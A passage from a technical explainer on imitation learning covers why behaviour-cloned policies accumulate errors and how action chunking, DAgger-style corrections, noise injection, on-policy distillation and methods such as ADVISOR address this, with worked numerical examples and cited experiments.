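The result is surprising because the systems are *stable*, meaning that the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially, both when nobody is controlling them and when the teacher is. The teacher is also simple, with actions that depend only on the current situation and change smoothly with it. The result holds for any method that trains a copy only on recordings of the teacher, provided the copy is simple in the same way and either never acts at random or adds the same random noise in every situation.

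#### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems that we cannot tell apart using the recordings alone. Each system's state has two parts, which we can call drift and speed. Drift is always zero in the recordings that matter here, so they show how the teacher responds to speed but not how the teacher would respond to drift.

Suppose the copy reproduces the recorded response to speed, and responds to a drift of x with a correction of a·x, where a is a number that training has to settle somehow. With one choice of the proof's settings, the drift at the next step is

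(1.2 + a)x in the first system, and (a − 0.95)x in the second.

The first system's teacher uses a = −1.2 and the second's uses a = 0.95, so each removes any drift in a single step. The drift shrinks in the first system only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in the second only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a shrinks the drift in both. The best compromise, −0.125, multiplies the size of the drift by 1.075 at each step in either system, which makes it nearly 1,400 times as large after 100 steps.

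A small error elsewhere in the task is enough to start the drift. Both systems would settle on their own if the copy did nothing. But in the first system, the speed normally counteracts the drift, and the teacher's recorded response cancels that effect. The copy learns this response from the teacher's data and carries it into situations the data doesn't cover, where it removes the system's natural protection.

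Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a stable system and found that a behaviour-cloned copy performed worse in use as training went on, even while its held-out loss was falling. Random actions eventually did better than all the learned policies they tested, because the system damped their effects and nothing amplified the errors.

This construction is a deliberately bad case. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and its copies did not get worse over longer runs in Foster and colleagues' tests. But held-out loss can be a poor guide in more ordinary systems too. Many robots have a low-level controller that moves the joints towards target positions the copy outputs. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that, in a standard model, the same errors in these targets cause larger position errors if the controller is stiffer and smaller ones if it has more damping. An engineer who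 picks the controller settings with the lowest held-out loss could therefore pick the wrong ones.

#### Ways out

One remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations. If the teacher's runs include enough small drifts in every direction, they show how to respond to drift, and the two systems no longer look the same. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of plain behaviour cloning then grows only in proportion to H, even in systems that would be unstable without the teacher. Pomerleau's shifted road images served a similar purpose.

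Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, widen the range of recorded situations by adding noise to the teacher's actions. In driving, this would mean jolting the wheel at random while recording what the driver intended to do. The recordings then include recoveries, but the copy isn't trained to make the jolts. Some runs must stay free of noise, or the recordings will include too little of the normal path. On two simulated robots, collecting such data in one round worked about as well as methods that collect the teacher's data over several rounds.

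Another option is a less simple copy, such as a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it. The amount and kind of randomness can therefore vary with the situation. Simchowitz and colleagues show how this might help with a policy that flips a coin. Suppose the current drift is x and the next will be either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u, where u is the copy's action, and the copy cannot know which. If it flips a coin to choose between u = 1.5x and u = −1.5x, it has an even chance of removing the drift completely at each step. This makes failure rarer but much larger when it happens. After ten steps, drift remains in only about one run in 1,000, but in that run it has grown 59,000-fold.

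In simulations of the difficult system, diffusion policies did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and better still when they committed to several actions at a time. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system can be unstable when left alone, no choice of policy or training method can rule out exponential growth in errors using only the teacher's ordinary runs, so the demonstrations have to change.

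### The dispute over action chunking

Nearly all leading robot policies use *action chunking*, in which the copy observes the situation once, predicts the next several actions, and carries out some or all of them before observing again. This is odd from an engineer's point of view, because a controller that observes more often should be able to correct its errors sooner.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of chunking to stability. A copy that reacts to its own drift may make the drift worse. While it carries out a chunk of actions, it does not react, so a stable system has time to damp the drift. The researchers prove that fairly short chunks are enough, provided that the copy's actions would stabilise some system, even if not the real one.

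In a test on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated assembly task for a robot arm, the teacher was a neural network that always acted the same way in a given situation, and the copy could see everything the teacher saw. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions still greatly improved the success rate, so hidden information could not fully explain the benefit of chunking. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without a stabilising low-level controller, chunking badly hurt performance.

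Two papers from August 2026 give other explanations. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunking mainly makes up for a copy's short memory. Human teachers pause, make several attempts to line up a part, and follow plans that don't show on camera. A copy that sees only the last two camera frames cannot tell how long it has been pausing, so it may hover over a table leg indefinitely. With chunks, it commits to a movement long enough to get past the pause.

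Zeng and colleagues compared human teachers with scripted ones whose actions depended only on what the copy could see. In all four simulated tasks, copies of humans did best with chunks of intermediate length, while copies of the scripted teachers did best when they took a new observation after every action. When the researchers added hidden pauses and plans to the scripted teacher in one task, screwing a leg onto a table, longer chunks became useful again.

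They used the same task to measure how much compounding error mattered. With only 100 demonstrations, even the copy of the simple scripted teacher did best when it carried out four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding error played a part. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best number of actions to carry out at a time only slightly, and three rounds of corrections from the teacher also had little effect on it. A longer memory had a much larger effect. With 1,000 demonstrations, copies that remembered 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory copy.

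Chunking combines acting on old observations with committing to a sequence of actions. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) separate the two with a "delayed" copy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, ordinary copies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunking copies 89.2% and delayed copies 94.0%, so committing to a sequence was unnecessary on those tasks.

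An older observation can help for two reasons. People react with a delay, and in the Libero recordings, the camera view from ten steps earlier predicted the person's action better than the current view did. The copy had also drifted less at that earlier point, so the older observation looks more like the training data. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an ordinary copy's error can grow like 2ᴴ, while chunking and delay by k steps both limit the growth to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, these are about 10³⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰. Both numbers are far too large to guarantee anything in practice, but the result shows that delay can reduce compounding error as much as chunking does.

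On Tool Hang, delay alone gave only part of the benefit of chunking. Ordinary copies succeeded 28.0% of the time, delayed copies 51.6% and chunking copies 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to "implicit ensembling". A chunking copy learns to predict each action from observations of several different ages, so it acts like several predictors whose errors partly cancel out. When they used a chunking copy's predictions with a delay chosen at random for each step, the success rate was 71.8%, nearly as high as with chunking.

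The two August papers agree that human teachers' dependence on the past is part of the explanation, but disagree about how large a part. On Libero, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a task's human demonstrations depended on the past and how much chunking helped. The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. Libero provides 50 demonstrations per task, and Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100 on Tool Hang. Zeng and colleagues found that compounding error became a minor factor only from about 200 demonstrations, and they also suggest that small datasets may explain the Tool Hang result.

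However, their evidence that compounding error is modest comes from a single task, and another task may need far more than 200 demonstrations. It also concerns why chunking helps, a narrower question than whether mistakes compound at all.

### Which theory applies to which task

How fast errors grow depends most on the kind of action, then on whether the copy can represent the teacher and which situations the demonstrations cover. The table gives the fastest growth each theory allows, and errors in a particular task may grow much more slowly.

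| Kind of task | How fast the outcome gap can grow | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Choices from a list; realizable; consistent teacher; one policy for all steps | H log\|Π\| / n, or log\|Π\| / n if a run simply succeeds or fails | Foster and colleagues |
| Choices from a list; misspecified; teacher visits all the copy's situations | μHCε | Spencer and colleagues |
| Choices from a list; misspecified; copy reaches situations the teacher never did | H²ε | Ross and Bagnell |
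| Continuous actions; stable system; simple, smooth copy | Exponential in H, though chunking can prevent it | Simchowitz and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Continuous actions; system unstable when left alone | Exponential in H, unless the demonstrations are spread out | Simchowitz and colleagues |

A small language model trained on a larger one's text belongs near the top of the table if it has enough capacity to represent its teacher, and further down if it does not. A robot arm with a good position controller belongs in the fourth row, and a drone that would crash without constant control belongs in the fifth.

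The purchasing copy chooses between two answers, so the results for continuous actions do not apply to it. But it probably cannot represent the manager exactly, since the manager knows things that aren't in the log, and the copy's mistakes lead to requests that the manager never saw. It therefore belongs in the third row. With an ε of 1% and 6,000 requests a quarter, H²ε is 360,000. The company could earn only 6,000 points in a quarter, so the bound does not rule out losing all of them. The actual loss depends on how many of the copy's mistakes have limited effects, like a delayed stationery order, and how many affect every later decision, like a contract.

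## What is gained by letting the teacher correct the copy during training?

The purchasing company's log contains no disputed invoices from suppliers without a tax number, because the manager never accepted such suppliers. The company could get the missing examples by letting the copy run for a while and asking the manager how to handle the cases it encounters. This is called *interactive imitation*, training in which the teacher labels or corrects situations that the copy itself has reached.

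The best-known method is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It works like this:

1. The teacher does the task, and engineers train a first copy on the recording.
2. The copy does the task, and engineers record the situations it reaches.
3. The teacher says what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new copy on everything.
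5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever copy does best in a final test.

In the early rounds, the teacher can also take over some of the copy's decisions, chosen at random. Otherwise the first copies may spend most of their time in situations that a better copy will never reach.

### What the guarantee promises

The proof for DAgger concerns each round's copy and its errors in the situations that copy reaches itself. Retraining on all the data so far is a *no-regret* strategy, provided the loss function has a suitable curved shape. This means that over many rounds the copies' average error comes close to ε, the lowest average error that any single policy could have achieved in the same situations. At least one copy must do no worse than the average, so at least one has an error rate of about ε in the situations it reaches itself.

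With that error rate, ε, the outcome gap is at most about μHε plus a constant, where μ is the recoverability. The number of training rounds needed to reach this bound grows roughly in proportion to μH.

Suppose H is 1,000 and ε is 0.1%. If a teacher who takes over after a mistake can limit the loss to 2 points, μHε is 2 points, while the H²ε bound for behaviour cloning is 1,000. But if the task is to walk along a ledge and a fall can't be undone, an early fall loses nearly 1,000 points even if the teacher takes over. Then μ is nearly as large as H, so μHε is nearly as large as H²ε. Labels from after the fall are useless because no action can help by then. DAgger might still teach a copy to step back from the edge in time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

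The ε in this bound is measured over every situation that any of the copies reached, including those caused by the early copies' mistakes, and is not the held-out error from the log. A simple policy may be unable to fit all of these situations.

### A kart that stops falling off

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human teacher on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. When a kart falls off the track, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. The kart moves at a fixed speed, so the copy only has to steer. Five times a second, the copy computes a joystick position between −1 and 1 as a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. Each of 20 rounds added one lap of data, about 1,000 labelled images. The researchers counted falls per lap.

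Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data. The person's laps were nearly all alike, so later laps added little information about how to recover from a mistake. An earlier interactive method, which chooses at random between the policies from different rounds, still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger copy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The task suits DAgger because a fallen kart soon gets going again, so μ is small.

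In a second experiment, the copy played Super Mario Bros., and the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The teacher always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a cloned copy that ended up against one had no example to follow and often stayed stuck there. DAgger's copies also got stuck during training, but the teacher then supplied the correct action, and they learned to get free. They travelled an average distance of 2,980 out of roughly 4,250 per stage. The average rose to 3,030 when the teacher made some of the early decisions, perhaps because less of the data then showed Mario stuck in the same place.

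### What labelling asks of people

Working out what to do in a situation created by someone else's mistakes is easy for a planning program but harder for a person. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then added 40 more in one condition and labelled 40 of the copy's own runs in the other. They labelled each run by watching it at half speed and using a mouse to show how the arm should have moved. Copies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and copies trained partly on labels succeeded about 40% of the time.

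The labels were a poor record of what the students would have done. When five of them tried to reproduce their own demonstrations with the mouse, the correlation between the labels and their real movements was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. People labelling a video have to imagine the effect of each push, without the immediate feedback that lets them adjust the next one when they steer the arm.

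The unfinished copies also got into positions that called for backing up or turning sharply, manoeuvres the task itself hardly requires. Later copies had to learn these too, and their average error in arm extension on held-out data was 3.4 mm, compared with 2.1 mm for copies trained only on demonstrations.

More labels do not always solve this problem. Laskey and colleagues describe a race where the road splits into a paved road and a muddy track. If an early copy takes the muddy track, nearly all its corrections are about driving in mud. A copy that drives well in mud then has a low average error, even though it gets the one important decision, which road to take, wrong. They prove that if a copy is too simple to act differently on the two branches, DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data, while behaviour cloning finds the best one. In their example, this risk shrinks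 quickly as the number of initial demonstrations grows.

Labelling is also tedious. The kart experiment used about 20,000 labels for a single track, and a tired teacher's labels contain the random slips that make recordings hard to learn from.

DAgger also has to let the copy act before it is fully trained, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a road. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk and found that the policies DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less reward than the teacher. At the purchasing company, a copy performing that badly during training would pay forged invoices.

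### Letting the person take over

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that when control switches at random between a human driver and the copy, the switching can feel to the driver like a lag in the steering, and the driver may change their behaviour to compensate. In their "human-gated" version, the person watches the copy drive, takes over when the situation looks dangerous, steers back to safety and then hands back control. The copy learns only from what the person does while fully in control.

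The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same copy, trained on 10,000 of a person's actions, and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds as the copy gained more control. The researchers suspect the apparent lag had begun to degrade the person's labels.

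The copies also drove a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. Over 5,000 recorded steps, the cloned copy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger copy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger copy did neither. This is too little driving to show that HG-DAgger is safer than DAgger.

HG-DAgger needs a person who watches constantly and reacts quickly. For example, a purchasing manager who reads every order to catch the copy's mistakes saves no time.

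### Letting the copy ask for help

A copy can instead hand control to the teacher when its answer is uncertain. In Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer's *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), the copy is a group of neural networks trained for the same task, whose answers tend to spread out more in unfamiliar situations. The copy may act only if this spread, called *doubt*, is small and its average answer is close to the teacher's. The method assumes that experts avoid danger, so a situation unlike any in their data is more likely to be dangerous.

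Kelly and colleagues found some support for this in their driving simulation. They set a limit on doubt based on the moments when the person took over. Copies started in situations above the limit had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those started below it.

But some dangerous situations are familiar to the copy from its training. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) used a task in which a robot picks up a ring and threads it over a peg. Every successful demonstration includes the moment when the ring meets the peg, yet a small error there can make the attempt fail. Comparing the copy's action with the teacher's doesn't show how dangerous a situation is either, because a large difference is harmless while the gripper moves through empty space, and a small one can matter when the gripper closes on an object.

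ThriftyDAgger therefore requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or the estimated chance of success from there is low. The person sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps. The algorithm then requests help when either unfamiliarity or the estimated risk of failure is in the top 1% of values so far.

In the ring task, every method started from 30 demonstrations, and behaviour cloning received extra ones to match the help the others got. The comparison included two older methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, in which the copy requests help when it predicts that its action would differ from the teacher's. The table gives averages for successful training runs, and then each finished copy's successes without help.

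| Method | Who starts a takeover | Takeovers per run | Teacher's actions per run | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | Copy | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | Copy | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Copy | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the teacher least often but kept them at the controls for twice as many actions as HG-DAgger did, so some of its lead may come from more data. Data can't explain the whole lead, because a version of ThriftyDAgger without the test for unfamiliar situations still used 35.1 of the teacher's actions per run but succeeded only 49 times. SafeDAgger interrupted the teacher most often and did no better than behaviour cloning.

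Reducing interruptions matters more when one person supervises several robots. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a memory card game between requests for help. With ThriftyDAgger, they took over 7.9 times on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 22.1 takeovers and 3.0 tasks with SafeDAgger. With HG-DAgger, the participants had to watch all three robots instead of playing, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks.

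Hoque and colleagues also trained a real surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. Behaviour cloning never succeeded in 15 attempts, while HG-DAgger succeeded 10 times and ThriftyDAgger 12. When people could still step in after training, both interactive methods succeeded every time.

Liu and colleagues provide a bound for a teacher who intervenes according to what is at stake. The teacher takes over whenever the copy's next action would lose more than p points, assuming the teacher makes all the later decisions. The outcome gap is then at most

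pH + δεH²,

where δ is the share of steps at which the teacher takes over and ε is the copy's error rate on the recorded corrections. If H is 1,000, ε is 0.1%, p is 0.001 and the teacher takes over at 1% of steps, the bound is 1 + 10 = 11 points, against 1,000 for behaviour cloning.

Recoverability does not appear in this formula, so the bound can be useful even when one mistake is fatal, if the teacher rarely has to step in. But applying the rule requires an estimate of how bad the consequences of each action would be, which a record of the teacher's choices does not contain.

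### Demonstrating recoveries

Engineers can also collect examples of recovery without letting the copy act. DART adds noise to the teacher's actions during demonstrations, much as Zhang and colleagues did, and adjusts the noise to resemble the copy's errors. Engineers train a first copy on a few clean demonstrations and measure how far and in which directions its actions differ from the teacher's. They then disturb the teacher's actions in the same way but more strongly, because the copy is likely to stray further in use than on the recordings.

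Four people used DART to teach a robot to push groceries aside and reach a bottle of mustard in a cupboard. Each gave 10 clean demonstrations, then 30 more at each of three noise levels, including zero. Without noise, the copies succeeded 49% of the time. They succeeded 79% of the time with noise set to three times the first copy's squared error, and 72% with six times. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the people to handle.

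In the humanoid simulation, DART's final copies did as well as DAgger's, but collecting the data lowered the teacher's reward by only 5%.

The purchasing company could try a version of this by deliberately approving a few small orders that the manager had blocked, then recording how the manager handles the disputes that follow. The company would limit its losses by choosing the orders, and the manager would respond to real disputes instead of imagining them.

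### What interaction cannot improve

Foster and colleagues asked whether interaction helps in general when the copy can represent the teacher exactly and uses one policy for all steps. Under these conditions, behaviour cloning's loss grows only in proportion to H if the teacher is consistent. They prove that no interactive method can improve on this in the worst case without further assumptions. Their proof uses a task with two situations, two actions and two candidate teachers, where every method has an expected loss of at least a constant times H/n after n runs, even though μ is only 1.

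Suppose two possible managers differ only in how they handle orders during a dock strike. Strikes last a whole quarter and occur in one quarter out of 50 on average. After 50 quarters, there is a 36% chance that none has happened. In that case the copy has to guess what the manager would do, and if it guesses wrong, it will mishandle every order in the next strike. Interactive training doesn't help, because the manager labels only the requests that come up, and nothing the copy does can cause a strike.

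In practice, the company would ask the manager about strikes. This resembles one of the ways Foster and colleagues say interaction can still help. If a particular situation would reveal the teacher's policy, a method that deliberately seeks out that situation can learn very quickly. DAgger doesn't do this, because it asks only about situations the copy happens to reach.

Interaction can also help when the copy uses a separate rule for each step. Ignoring smaller terms, the bound on the loss then falls from H log|Π| / n to μ log|Π| / n.

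In other tasks, the teacher's behaviour is hard to imitate but mistakes are easy to repair. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the teacher's first move follows a complicated random pattern. Behaviour cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the pattern, while DAgger can get the first move wrong and quickly learn to correct it with the second. In a similar task, a teacher who reports how much worse each action would make the outcome can reduce the training data needed by an arbitrarily large amount, but only if the copy can interact.

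Some of the clearest gains appear when the copy cannot represent the teacher, a case Foster and colleagues mostly leave open. The kart's copy, for example, was only a weighted sum of pixel colours. In simulations of 100 random grids, Laskey and colleagues found that corrections gave a large advantage to a simple linear copy but almost none to a decision tree detailed enough to represent the teacher.

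The ring-threading copies were neural networks, and they still gained a great deal from corrections. But they started with only 30 demonstrations, and their movements were continuous, which can make ordinary demonstrations badly misleading.

### When the teacher is a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it continues. A student model trained only on its teacher's writing learns to continue good text, but later has to continue text it wrote itself.

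Ross and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which the copy read handwritten words letter by letter and could use its guess at one letter to help with the next. Without this help, it identified 82% of letters correctly. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and to 85.5% when DAgger supplied the copy's own guesses. Training on its own guesses more than doubled the benefit of using the previous letter.

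*On-policy distillation* applies the same idea to large language models. The student writes an answer, and a teacher, usually a larger model, computes how likely it would have been to choose each token after the same preceding text. If s is the text so far and a is the student's next token, the token's score is

log π*(a | s) − log π̂(a | s).

Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely. Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54", and it gave "54" a probability of 0.5 where the teacher gives it 0.01. If "54" is treated as one token, its score is ln(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. Later steps may still score well if they follow sensibly from the wrong number, so the scores help to locate the mistake, which a single mark for the final answer would not do.

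The score, averaged over the student's own writing, is the negative of the KL divergence weighted by the student's behaviour. This version of the divergence penalises the student only lightly for omitting things the teacher would write. A small student can therefore concentrate on the part of its teacher's behaviour that it can reproduce well, though it may lose some of the variety.

Most of the difficulties with human teachers disappear when the teacher is a model, because a model does not get tired or overcorrect for a lag. A bad practice answer from the student also does no harm if nobody uses it. The teacher can score all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, whereas it would have to write its own answer one token at a time. However, the student has to keep writing new answers during training, while engineers can reuse a fixed collection of the teacher's texts.

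If the student can represent the teacher, Foster and colleagues' theorem implies that on-policy distillation has no general advantage over training on the teacher's texts, though it may still help with particular tasks. A much smaller student often can't represent its teacher, so it may gain more from having its own writing corrected.

The teacher's scores are useful only if it can judge the student's drafts. After a long series of errors, a draft may be unlike anything in the teacher's training data, and the teacher's probabilities may be a poor guide to how to recover. The student also gets no practice in situations that don't come up during training. If a teacher refuses requests containing a rare trigger phrase that no training prompt contains, on-policy distillation gives the student no direct training in refusing those requests.

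## What if the teacher knows something the copy cannot see?

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the right door earns 1 point, and opening the wrong one loses 1. Before choosing, a player can give up 0.2 points to look behind the doors. The teacher already knows where the prize is, so the teacher always opens the right door without looking and earns 1 point.

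The teacher knows which door to open. It opens the left door in half the recordings and the right door in the other half, and nothing the copy can see distinguishes the two cases. Even with unlimited data, behaviour cloning learns to pick a door at random, which earns 0 on average. The copy would do best to look first, which earns 0.8, but the teacher never demonstrated this.

This is an *information gap*, where the teacher acts on something the copy cannot observe. (Some papers call it the "imitation gap", a name others use for the outcome gap.) The copy earns 1 point less than the teacher. It unavoidably loses 0.2 points finding out where the prize is, and it loses the other 0.8 by imitating someone who didn't need to find out.

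Training penalizes looking more than guessing. A copy that picks a door at random has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A copy that always looks assigns zero probability to the teacher's action, so its loss is infinite. DAgger doesn't help, because a teacher who labels the copy's runs would still tell it to open a door straight away.

A purchasing manager might know from years of phone calls which suppliers are in financial trouble. The manager then has no reason to order credit reports, so the log contains none, and the copy doesn't learn to order them.

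### Averaging over what the copy cannot see

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, describe the problem formally. Let f(s) be the part of situation s that the copy can observe. If two situations have the same f(s), the copy has to treat them alike. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, behaviour cloning produces

π̂(o) = E[π*(s) | f(s) = o],

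which is the teacher's policy averaged over all the situations that look like o to the copy.

To prove this, we can group the recordings by what the copy sees, o. If the teacher chose each action a in a fraction p(a) of the recordings in one group, the copy's average loss on that group is −Σ p(a) log π̂(a | o). This loss is smallest when the copy gives each action a probability of p(a).

Averaging can lower the copy's score even when there is no option to look. If the prize is behind the left door 60% of the time, the copy opens the left door 60% of the time and the right door 40%. It finds the prize in 52% of runs and scores 0.04 points on average, while always opening the left door would score 0.2. Engineers can fix this by making the copy take its most probable action, but the copy still won't look when it has that option.

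ADVISOR, a remedy from Weihs and colleagues, relies less on imitation in situations where the copy cannot match the teacher. It trains an auxiliary policy by imitation alone and measures the KL divergence, d, between the teacher's policy and the auxiliary one in each situation. The main policy then learns from an imitation loss with weight w = e^(−αd), where α is a constant the engineers choose, and a reinforcement learning loss (trial and error guided by rewards) with weight 1 − w.

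At the start of the two-door game, d is ln 2. If α is 4, imitation has a weight of 1/16, so the copy learns mostly from rewards and can find out that looking leads to more reward. After looking, the copy can see the prize and match the teacher exactly, so d is close to 0 and imitation has nearly full weight.

The researchers tested ADVISOR on a harder game with four doors. The first door always gives 1 point but needs a ten-digit code, which is the same in every run. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two lose 2 points each, and only the teacher knows which door is the good one. A copy that imitates the teacher picks one of the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. A learner that relies on rewards has to find the code among 59,049 possibilities.

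The appendix to *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* describes another test, in which the copy must cross a dark grid without stepping in lava. The copy can switch on a light, but the teacher never does because it already knows the map. The table shows average rewards. A reward of 1 is the best a copy can expect in the door game and the maximum in the lava tasks.

| Training | Four doors | Lava, light stays on | Lava, light lasts one step |
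|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Imitation and rewards, without adaptive weights | −0.17 | 0 | 0.04 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Weihs and colleagues designed some of these tasks to expose the information gap. The results were less one-sided in realistic simulated homes. When the copy had to reach a given position, it succeeded 88.2% of the time with ADVISOR, 79.0% with rewards alone and 76.7% with imitation alone. When it had to find a type of object, it succeeded 31.6% of the time with rewards alone, 29.9% with ADVISOR and 13.6% with imitation alone.

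Another option is a less informed teacher. In a game where the copy had to find a goal in one corner of a grid, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the copy could see. Copies did nearly as well as possible when the teacher could see exactly as far as they could, but much worse when it could see even slightly further.

### Driving with different senses

A human driver can hear a horn that a car without microphones would miss, while the car's sensors cover the driver's blind spots. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that learns from drivers in clear weather and then has to drive in fog. The car should slow down, but the drivers had no reason to demonstrate this in clear weather.

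In one experiment, copies drove with a restricted view in a simulator based on recordings of real traffic. Some learned by behaviour cloning alone, while others also practised in the simulator, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Among copies that could see only four metres in every direction, practice with penalties reduced the share of scenarios in which the car left the road from 7.2% to 4.3%. Among copies that could see only a 120-degree cone extending four metres, it reduced the share of time steps with a collision from 5.7% to 3.7%, even though the copies' driving became less like the human drivers'. Copies trained with penalties often braked hard when something came into view, whereas the people had seen it earlier and slowed down smoothly.

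This is weaker evidence about the information gap than it may seem, because penalties also helped copies with an unrestricted view, which left the road in 6.7% of scenarios instead of 7.8%. Grislain and colleagues point out that even these copies lacked some of what human drivers perceive. But practising in the simulator also showed the copies the results of their own mistakes, which could have helped even without an information gap. Among the copies trained by cloning alone, those that saw only four metres left the road slightly less often than those with a full view.

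### Latching

A memory of the driver's recent actions can give the copy clues to what the driver has noticed, but the copy may learn just to repeat those actions. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and switches between braking and not braking every five seconds. A copy that always repeats the driver's last action will agree with the driver 98% of the time. Once the copy is driving, the last action is its own, so if it starts off without braking, it never brakes.

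This is called *latching*. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is almost always still braking, so a copy that brakes once by mistake will keep braking. Researchers have also reported latching in steering and acceleration.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A copy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. If engineers cover the dashboard, the copy has to learn to watch for pedestrians instead.

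They also cite an experiment in a realistic driving game, in which one copy saw the car's recent path and another did not. The copy that saw the path predicted held-out human actions better, with a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove about half as far as the other copy, and people had to intervene 2.9 times on average, compared with 1.3.

#### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

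De Haan and colleagues argue that the copy treats an effect of the teacher's action as its cause. The light and the braking always occur together in the recordings, so ordinary training cannot determine which causes the other. To fix this, they train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets in the real task and keep those that earn the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this took only tens of runs.

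Spencer and colleagues disagree with de Haan and colleagues' diagnosis. In causal inference, a *confounder* is a common cause that makes two things occur together, and it does the most harm when it is hidden. Spencer and colleagues found no hidden confounder in the experiments, because the copy could see everything that influenced the teacher. With enough varied data and a model able to represent the teacher, behaviour cloning would learn to ignore the light. They therefore attribute the failure to limited data or an inadequate model, made worse by distribution shift. Cloning did reasonably well when they used better optimisation and different models to repeat experiments in which it had reportedly done badly.

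Both sides agree that the copy relies on an input that predicts the teacher's actions in the recordings but misleads the copy in use. Their dispute mainly affects the choice of remedy. De Haan and colleagues would find the misleading input and remove it. Spencer and colleagues would keep it, because smooth driving often depends on knowing the previous action, and would use a simulator to correct for the shift.

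De Haan and colleagues' own results partly support each side. On some tasks, copies that could see the previous action caught up when given many more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. On others, they still lagged at every amount of data tested.

Later researchers still use the causal account. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading input and tries to remove its influence using recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary each run's starting situation to identify which inputs to hide.

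Spencer and colleagues accept that even unlimited data will not prevent the failure if something that influences the teacher really is hidden from the copy.

### When history helps

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues) studies cases where the copy starts without information the teacher has but can gradually infer it. In the simplest task, one of five levers is correct throughout each run. The teacher knows which one and pulls it 80% of the time, and otherwise pulls one of the others at random. The copy does not know which lever is correct, but after each pull it receives a "right" or "wrong" signal that is accurate 70% of the time. With enough pulls, it should be able to work out which lever is correct.

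Suppose the copy starts by pulling lever 1 at random, and the signal is "wrong". The probability that lever 1 is correct should fall from 20% to

0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 10%.

But the teacher made every pull in the recordings, and a teacher who knows the answer seldom pulls any particular wrong lever (5% of the time for each). A copy that interprets its own pull as if the teacher had made it arrives at

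(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.7) ≈ 63%.

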